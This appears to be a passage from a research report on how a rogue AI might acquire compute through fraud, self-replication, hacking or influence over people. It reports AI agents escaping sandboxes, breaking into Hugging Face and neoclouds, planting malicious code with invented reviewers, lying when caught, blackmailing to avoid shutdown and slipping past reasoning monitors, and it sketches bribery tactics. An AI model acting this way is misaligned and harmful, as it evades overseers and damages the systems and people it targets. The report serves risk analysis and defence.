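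Later models improved quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups, on which the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time and two models passed 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models were still better at obtaining compute and money than at installing themselves on machines and keeping their access. The Institute considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

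A model can do well on average at separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete all of them. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one complete success would rise to 75%, provided that the failures did not alert anyone. Account sign-ups are easy to repeat, as PurpleUrchin showed, but a failed attempt to steal the weights could end the plan.

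Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the later steps in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They told agents to keep a service available on a cluster of machines, where an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service. Adding copies to the existing installation helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. The agent had to create a separate installation that the process would not touch.

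Most of the 21 model versions noticed the problem and started more copies, but few found the lasting solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 70% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, while fourteen versions never found it. Gemini 2.5 Flash often started far more copies than it needed but succeeded only 20% of the time. The agents already had permission to use the cluster and did not have to rent or steal anything. They were also following an instruction to keep the service running, so the test measures ability and gives little evidence about what a model would choose to do.

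*SOCK* (2025), another test of self-copying, recorded success in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. All these results probably understate what the best models could do in late 2026, because developers have released much more capable models since the tests. But the simulated fraud checks may be easier to pass than real ones.

### Could sellers refuse to serve an AI?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether sellers could keep a rogue AI from renting compute. Some think payment is the easiest step to block. An AI might steal money in ways that are hard to prevent, but it would have to spend the money at businesses that governments can inspect and fine. An operation with many agents would also become easier to detect as it grew.

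Other researchers reply that an AI could start with too little compute for anyone to police. Eight-accelerator servers are a standard product, and some companies have rented them out while asking almost no questions. An AI could also pay people to set up a false start-up or to buy graphics cards in shops. Even if most countries tightened their rules, one country with lax rules might be enough. These researchers don't claim that rogue AIs could get even 5% of the world's accelerators.

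Much of the disagreement is about scale. Five per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 would be a million, while the foothold in this section needs 64, or eight servers. Sellers have little hope of finding every fraudulent order that small. They are much more likely to catch an order for 10,000 accelerators, because it requires a contract and weeks of contact with people. Checks on customers could therefore keep a rogue AI small for some time, even if they couldn't stop it from renting some compute. They would do less against an AI that breaks into machines and copies itself onto them ("Taking over machines that are already running").

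### Know-your-customer rules

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require sellers of AI compute to run know-your-customer checks on very large users. Sellers would verify a company's registration, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it). They would also ask what the compute is for, watch for large changes in usage and report high-risk customers to the government. Banks already do similar checks to prevent money laundering.

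Egan and Heim also mention AI systems as possible customers. In a footnote, they imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, and they say sellers should make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. But their checks would start only at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, to spare smaller customers. A foothold would stay far below that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for a customer's total use, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP):

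compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Even if 64 of them ran at full speed for a year, the total would be

10¹⁵ × 1 × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 64 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, by outside estimates, so the AI could run for about ten years before it reached the threshold.

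A much lower threshold would catch more footholds, but it would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that identity checks suit a few large customers with long training jobs, but not the everyday running of models, which involves vast numbers of small requests, many of them from software. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an objection that such checks would conflict with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially workable.

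A customer whom one company refuses can also split the work among several companies or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Companies could catch this by sharing information about their customers, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud companies report each customer's total use twice a year. These reports could reveal a gradual build-up of compute, but the thief who took METR's key would have finished months before the next one.

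Egan and Heim note that US financial regulators have struggled with shell companies, which criminals use to hide who is behind a transaction. Parks operated real companies and registered some accounts with their email addresses, so those accounts might have passed a check that the company exists. A check on beneficial owners would at least have revealed Parks's name. An AI has no legal identity of its own, so it would have to forge one, steal one or find a person willing to lend theirs. This makes the stricter checks more useful against an AI than against a human fraudster, unless the AI can get human help.

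In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, as Crowell's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains. The proposal drew on presidential orders from January 2021 and October 2023. The government repealed the second order in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The proposal was still unfinished in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

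Lawmakers have since concentrated on China's access to American chips. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had long held that renting out a chip over the internet is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

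BIS then issued a narrower rule under its existing powers, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) wants to stop customers from renting chips in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports.

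The rule gives data-centre owners a reason to find out who controls their larger customers, which could expose some false companies. But whether it applies depends on where the customer is based and how much compute they use, so an AI that rented eight servers through an American shell company would probably fall outside it.

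## Taking over machines that are already running

An AI could avoid paying for servers by taking over machines that its developer or another organisation already runs. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI agents have already broken out of containment and into outside systems, but that a full escape is still hypothetical.

### The developer's machines and other people's

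An AI on its developer's cluster (a group of linked servers) already has everything it needs except permission. Its weights are loaded, fast connections join the accelerators, and the developer expects AI agents to start programs there. The AI would need credentials to start its own jobs, or it could misuse a job someone had authorised, as ROME did with Alibaba's training GPUs. Safety researchers use the term "rogue deployment" for AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

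Taking someone else's machines involves more steps. The AI must get out of its own environment, find a machine with enough accelerators, break into it and gain the right to start programs there. It also has to bring its weights. Sending a 5-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes a little over an hour:

5,000 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 Gbit per second = 4,000 seconds

The developer can make this step much slower by limiting how much data the servers that hold the weights can send out. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, the same transfer would take 50 days. The AI could instead leave its weights behind and use the captured machine only to run commands, but the developer could then cut it off, as with a stolen API key.

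The signs that would reveal a takeover also depend on whose machines they are:

| Sign | On the developer's cluster | On someone else's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced jobs | Researchers wait longer for accelerators, or find fewer than the records show | The owner's programs slow down or crash |
| Power draw | Servers listed as idle use as much power as busy ones | The same, if the owner or the data centre measures it |
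| Bills | If the developer rents the cluster, the cloud company's invoice does not match the developer's own records | The owner pays for machines it did not start |
| Network traffic | Programs connect to outside addresses that their tasks do not need | Terabytes of data arrive from an unfamiliar address |

The number of chips taken over also affects how easily power readings would reveal it. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 64 of them use about 45 kilowatts, or less than 0.05% of the power of a 100-megawatt site. Ten thousand would use 7 megawatts, which the site's operators could hardly miss. For detecting a small takeover, readings from individual servers are more useful than the total for the site.

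An AI that stays on its developer's cluster gains compute but still depends on the developer, who can switch everything off. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) concluded that small rogue deployments inside AI companies were plausible in February and March 2026, but that robust ones were not.

### An experiment in breaking in and copying

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Palisade Research, gave an AI agent a single prompt telling it to take over a named server and put a working copy of an AI model on it. Earlier experiments had given the AI access to the target from the start, or had tested breaking in and copying separately.

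The server ran a website with one deliberate security flaw. Air and colleagues built four such websites, each with a different common type of flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a login and take full control of the machine. It then had to copy over the model's weights and the software that lets the model act as an agent, and start the copy. A run succeeded only if the copy answered requests.

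Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights are private, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table gives the results for the first website.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
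| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

An AI that wanted to copy itself would not refuse, so the rates that leave out refusals are the better measure of ability. They rose quickly between Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

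Breaking in was usually easier than getting a copy running. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 runs it accepted, but only six ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6, released three months later, failed while starting the copy in only a few runs.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack the next server. Copies made by Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against a second server in 9% of runs, and copies of those copies succeeded against a third in 6%. With one attempt at each server, the chance of completing the whole chain would be

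0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain on rented machines. It started in Canada with one prompt and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. That run shows that a chain is possible, but a single run gives no success rate.

These servers had no firewall for the website, no intrusion detection, and no staff looking for an attacker. Each also stored a login for the whole machine where the website could reach it, which is rare on real websites. The prompt named the target, and every target had suitable accelerators and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet.

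The weights were also small. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s. A 5-terabyte model is 42 times as large, so the agent would have to capture eight linked servers and keep control of all of them. It would also have to steal its own weights first, which the Claude and GPT models did not have to try.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders matter. The number of new copies that each copy makes is, on average,

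new copies = success rate × suitable servers it can attack before someone removes it

The population grows only if this number is above one. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers, and at 6% it would need to attack at least 17. Defenders lower both factors by blocking some attacks and removing some copies early. An AI that only wants to survive could keep about the same number of copies if each one replaced itself before the server's owner found it.

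### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Two months after the Palisade results, AI agents from OpenAI broke into a real company. OpenAI describes the incident in a technical report. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to capture a secret string called a flag. Some tasks may be impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model.

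OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared store inside OpenAI's network. The store ran on a product called Artifactory.

Agents had misused the store before. In May, during training, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and others began to answer and add notes. They also found flaws in the store that let them reach the internet through it. By early July they were using it so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests two days later, but the agents found another way out within a day.

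| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through the software store |
| 10 | An agent finds the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset |
| 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about activity in its own systems |
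| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents thought it might have material about their tasks. They uploaded specially made data files that made its servers reveal credentials and later run the agents' commands. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, the machines that process users' datasets. Within 13 hours of controlling the first worker, they had administrator rights on several clusters. They also downloaded four private collections of source code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

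The agents obtained some rented compute through a cloud customer's mistake. The customer had put a security-testing application on Modal, a cloud computing service, without protecting it with a login. The agents took control of the customer's container, an isolated space in which a program runs, and used it to run code and pass requests to other sites. Modal confirmed that the agents had not breached its own platform or the barriers between its customers.

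Starting on 9 July, another agent replaced a trusted image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in the software store with its own, so that the machine it had been told to attack would load the replacement and give the agent control. This was a small supply-chain attack, one that corrupts something the target trusts and receives from a supplier. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the false image. "Tampering with chips, firmware and updates" covers the same method on a larger scale.

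The agents also gained administrator rights inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a key that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain control as administrators. Agents then gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own clusters. Activity in these systems set off the alert that day, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Over the next few days they shut down the research model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights.

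### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

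OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a more specific motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

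Wijk and colleagues could read only a small share of the material themselves and relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Their investigation did not cover the attacks on OpenAI's own systems. But in both accounts, the agents under investigation were trying to pass a test.

The incident is therefore strong evidence of what such agents can reach but weak evidence that they want compute. The agents got administrator rights on another company's clusters and created new containers there, which an AI would have to do to start copies of itself. But OpenAI reports no attempt to take model weights out of its systems or to run a model on a captured machine. The Hugging Face workers prepared datasets, a job ordinary processors can do. The agents ran on OpenAI's accelerators throughout, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping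 the model.

An AI that did want compute could divide up the risk as these agents did, giving its riskiest break-ins to the copies with the least to lose. Many of the agents had seen their flag too early and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Others urged them to volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the group, and some did. The agents who expected to fail had an L close to zero in the inequality in "Why an AI would want more compute, and when it would leave the supply chain alone". Dividing the risk this way would work less well if the developer responded to one failure by shutting down every copy, as OpenAI eventually did.

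Agents run by ordinary users would be less likely to behave this way. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and tools it gives customers, the agents' tendency to attack outside the task fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. But a misaligned AI might well be a research model running without those safeguards, as most of the July agents were.

### Are neoclouds the next target?

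On 1 September 2026, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned on X that neoclouds had limited cybersecurity and that the next time agents went rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned more broadly in November that rogue agents could take over the internet.

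The research firm SemiAnalysis reproduces Sutskever's post in its industry review, *ClusterMAX 3.0*. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), who wrote the review, say that their own stories about neocloud security prompted the post. It is therefore more an expert's reading of their evidence than a separate piece of evidence.

SemiAnalysis had published those findings two days earlier. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe testing 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July. They used AI models with the normal safety limits on and looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. On some clusters they could see information about other customers, and on others they could break out of their own part of a shared server and take control of the whole machine.

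In the worst case, a series of flaws let researchers run programs on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using two of their own accounts. The flaws found across the tests exposed information about banks, universities, AI laboratories and the intelligence agency of a large country.

An AI looking for accelerators would want this kind of access, and finding the flaws took little skill. A neocloud would suit it much better than Hugging Face's workers did, because its accelerators are already linked and set up to run large models. Many neoclouds use the same Nvidia software, so one flaw might work against several of them (see "Where concentration helps the defence and where it hurts").

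Other people in the industry have mostly agreed with the criticism. Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* argues that software barriers within a shared server cannot reliably separate customers who rent GPUs. Hedgehog sells products that separate customers in other ways, so it gains if neoclouds accept this argument. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that a founder of the data company Databricks warned about these weaknesses in November.

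Some providers were slow to answer SemiAnalysis or confrontational, and Nanos and colleagues then told those companies' customers and investors about the flaws. Within 90 days, every provider had confirmed a fix in writing or let SemiAnalysis check it. The provider whose flaws had exposed the intelligence agency took less than a week. The flaws SemiAnalysis found are therefore gone, but it tracks 323 providers and tested only 25 this thoroughly. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders who report security flaws.

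Break-ins at AI companies have continued. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists several from the weeks before 30 November, including one at Lightning AI, a platform for building and running AI models, and one at Fireworks, which runs models for other companies. The list does not attribute either break-in to AI agents.

The tests support the security claim in Sutskever's warning, at least for the providers that SemiAnalysis examined. His prediction about what rogue agents will want goes beyond what the July incident showed, in which hundreds of agents had access to other people's machines and used it to investigate a test. A neocloud would mainly attract an AI that had lost its authorised compute, or expected to lose it soon.

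The shortage of accelerators would make such a theft easier to notice. Nanos and colleagues write in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that the supply of GPUs to rent "has gone to zero". If nearly every machine is rented, an intruder who takes eight servers is taking them from customers, who are likely to complain when their jobs stop.

The largest clusters are also better protected than the average neocloud server. Frontier AI companies usually rent whole physical machines that no other customer uses, and they generally give the neocloud read-only access to their systems. Flaws that let one customer reach another on the same server would not help an intruder there. Such flaws matter most on smaller, shared clusters, where an AI would have trouble finding 10,000 accelerators but might find the 64 it needs for a foothold.

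## Influence over people inside cloud, chip and equipment firms

An AI that wants thousands of accelerators, rather than the 64 it might find on a shared cluster, will probably have to deal with people. An employee at a cloud firm may read its request for a larger quota. Charles Parks made up an online school to get a larger quota.

Elsewhere in the chain, engineers approve changes to the software that runs data centres, and logistics staff decide where servers are shipped. Process engineers at foundries and equipment makers know things about chipmaking that are not fully documented. An AI cannot handle hardware or work on a factory floor itself, so it would need someone to do that for it.

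It could try to influence such people in four ways:

| Means | What the AI needs | What tends to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A believable identity and a request the person might normally grant | Someone checks the identity or the request another way |
| Payment | Money it can send without revealing who is paying, and a person willing to take it | Access logs, or an employee who reports the offer |
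| Threats | A damaging secret, or some other hold over the person | The victim tells someone |
| Trusted advice | A job in which the firm acts on its recommendations | Someone compares the advice with the facts or with a second opinion |

Any AI with an internet connection and some money can try the first two, but advice works only for an AI that the firm itself uses.

### Bribed agents, old colleagues and false employees

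In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its customer support agents outside the United States. The agents copied names, addresses, identity documents and other details of 69,461 customers. The criminals wanted to use these details to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered a $20 million reward for information about them, and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

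Bribed support agents began copying Coinbase's records in late December 2024, but the company didn't recognise the scheme until it received a ransom demand on 11 May 2025. It had already caught and fired individual agents for opening records they had no reason to view, without realising that the same people were paying them all. Support staff at a cloud company may be able to change what a customer can order, so a similar bribe there could secure access to accelerators.

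An AI could offer bribes to thousands of people at once, but each offer adds to the risk that someone reports it. Suppose it approaches 50 employees, each with a 2% chance of accepting and a 20% chance of reporting the offer. The chance that at least one accepts is about 64%, but the chance that nobody reports it is about one in 70,000. If it instead picks five people who are each 20% likely to accept and 20% likely to report it, the chance that at least one accepts is about the same (67%), but the chance that nobody reports it is about one in three. These numbers are invented, but an AI would probably gain more from knowing whom to ask than from asking many people.

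Chip firms have lost secrets to people with contacts inside them. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that an engineer who had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-factory equipment, repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They say he wanted to help Tokyo Electron's etching machines qualify for TSMC's new production lines. The requests ran from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025. TSMC's monitoring then detected unusual file access, and the company went to the authorities in July 2025. Prosecutors charged three people that August, seeking up to 14 years in prison, and charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary in December.

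In July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for breaking sanctions by passing information about chip-making to a contact in Russia. An AI could not do much with such information unless it also had a factory ("Attacks on chokepoint firms and the diversion of chips").

North Korea's remote workers are probably the closest human parallel to an AI, because their employers never meet them either. They apply for programming jobs under stolen or invented identities and send their wages home. Christina Chapman, of Arizona, kept the laptops that employers sent them, so the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million over about three years. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

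In 2024, KnowBe4, which sells security training, hired one such worker as a software engineer after he passed four video interviews and a background check. He lasted less than an evening because his new laptop began loading malware. The company's security software raised an alert, and staff cut the machine off about 25 minutes later. Many of the others lasted much longer because they did the work they were paid for and did nothing that monitoring would detect.

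An AI could presumably do a remote programmer's work as well. It would still need a face for the interviews, identity documents, a bank account and an address for the laptop, so it might need a human accomplice like Chapman. Every model in the RepliBench tests failed at faking identity documents, although image generators have improved since. Once hired, the AI would have a salary and lawful access to some of the firm's systems.

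### Two years of helpfulness

The most patient known campaign of this kind targeted Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a small set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a harmless improvement, and more followed. In the spring of 2022 other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow updates and urging Collin to bring in another maintainer. Those accounts had almost no other history and were probably part of the same campaign.

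Collin gradually handed over more of the work. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many of the machines that installed that version.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the malicious code by accident. While measuring something else, he noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release. By then the code was in test versions of several Linux distributions but had not reached most of the stable versions that companies run on their servers.

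Ordinary controls would not have stopped Jia Tan early, because Jia Tan spent two years making useful contributions and, in a sense, earning the trust. An AI could keep up dozens of such identities at once, with little effort for each, but it would have to keep its foothold the whole time. "Why an AI would want more compute, and when it would leave the supply chain alone" assumes that an AI that has been cut off has a 10% chance of losing its foothold each month. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of surviving the 28 months between Jia Tan's first contribution and the backdoor. The plan makes more sense for an AI that its developer doesn't intend to switch off.

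### An AI that invented its own reviewers

In July 2026 an AI tried something similar in a day and a half. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. According to its *Incident Report*, the Institute ran seven models 122 times in total, gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the Institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

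Most of the actions came from one agent. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words connected with its task and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It then submitted a change that it described as a crash fix but that contained malicious code. The agent set up a second account to pose as another person and endorse the change (Willison 2026, quoting the Institute's technical report). It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read the project's pages.

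A GitHub user who suspected malware opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly control. The user also warned the others publicly. The agent denied everything and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It then used its second account to claim to have checked the code and found nothing wrong, timing the message to look independent. The Record reports that the agent also claimed to have included the malicious content by accident. A maintainer still refused the change.

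The Institute noticed these actions on 28 July, three days after the first, because data was leaving one of its machines through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people paying attention. Later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, much as OpenAI's agents did that month.

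Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the Institute had turned off the filters and put no limits on the network. Some critics suspected a stunt to promote the models or to justify rules against open-source AI, but the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected that idea, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Willison's point explains how the agent could reach strangers, but not why it invented colleagues to vouch for it, which nobody had asked it to do. The Institute had also misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed impossible to complete without going out of bounds, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

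### Why it kept going

The Institute published a follow-up on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model had honestly mistaken the maintainer for a simulated character. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added facts to it, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it what it thought of the attack.

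With about four facts added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when working on the task. With 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers have such a file. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported a conclusion that let the model go on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was most likely a desire to finish the task, though they had no access to the training that might have produced it. Arghire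 (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tried eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an attack on an outsider was possible but not allowed. The results show how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short:

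| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
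| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected them. One Mythos 5 run stalled because the agent could not get an email account or pass a CAPTCHA. A more capable model with the same inclinations would get further.

The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's rate may be misleading in the opposite direction, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed its victims were real.

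These agents were all trying to capture a flag rather than obtain compute, and they treated a stranger as an obstacle to that goal. An agent told to finish a training run by Friday would be in a comparable position if a colleague refused it more accelerators. Whether it would invent a manager to approve the request is conjecture, since nobody has published such a test. If the colleague looked the manager up, the invented manager would be easier to catch in a company than a fake identity on GitHub, where anyone can open an account.

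Järviniemi and colleagues also point out a problem for monitoring. Developers often use a second AI to read an agent's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, but the reasoning looks innocent if the agent has convinced itself that its victim is simulated. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason.

### Threats

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, is the best-known evidence that a model might threaten someone. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and would shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

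Critics objected that the scenario strongly steered the models toward blackmail by putting the secret next to the threat, leaving little time, and closing off gentler options. Anthropic acknowledged much of this at the time. The models may also have noticed that the scenario was contrived. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

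Those models are now old. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive, but its blackmail rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. So the improvement was partly real, but probably also depended in part on the model knowing that it was in a test.

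There is one real case of coercion, though it was clumsy. Lynch and colleagues recount that an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

Blackmail seems a poor way to get steady access to hardware. Someone who takes a bribe has a reason to keep quiet, but a blackmail victim may go to the police once exposure seems less frightening than the next demand. An AI that needs only a single approval might still try blackmail, and the easiest place to find a suitable secret is an inbox that a company has asked it to manage.

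### Advice from an AI that the firm relies on

An AI that firms already consult could influence them by slightly biasing its advice, and might not need to deceive a stranger or bribe or threaten anyone. It could do this when advising a cloud company on which customers should get scarce accelerators, or a laboratory on which chips to buy, and each answer would look like ordinary advice.

Some firms let AI influence how they use their hardware. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google had used the rule for over a year, and it recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Engineers can read and test the rule, a short piece of code, before they use it, which makes it much safer than a recommendation they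 have to take on trust.

People also rely on AI for security work, as with METR's faulty login page and much of the analysis of the Hugging Face break-in. Neither case shows any sign of intent. There is much less public evidence that cloud or chip firms let an AI decide who gets accelerators or which supplier wins a contract. No known case involves an AI slanting advice on these decisions for its own ends, so this part of the argument is conjecture.

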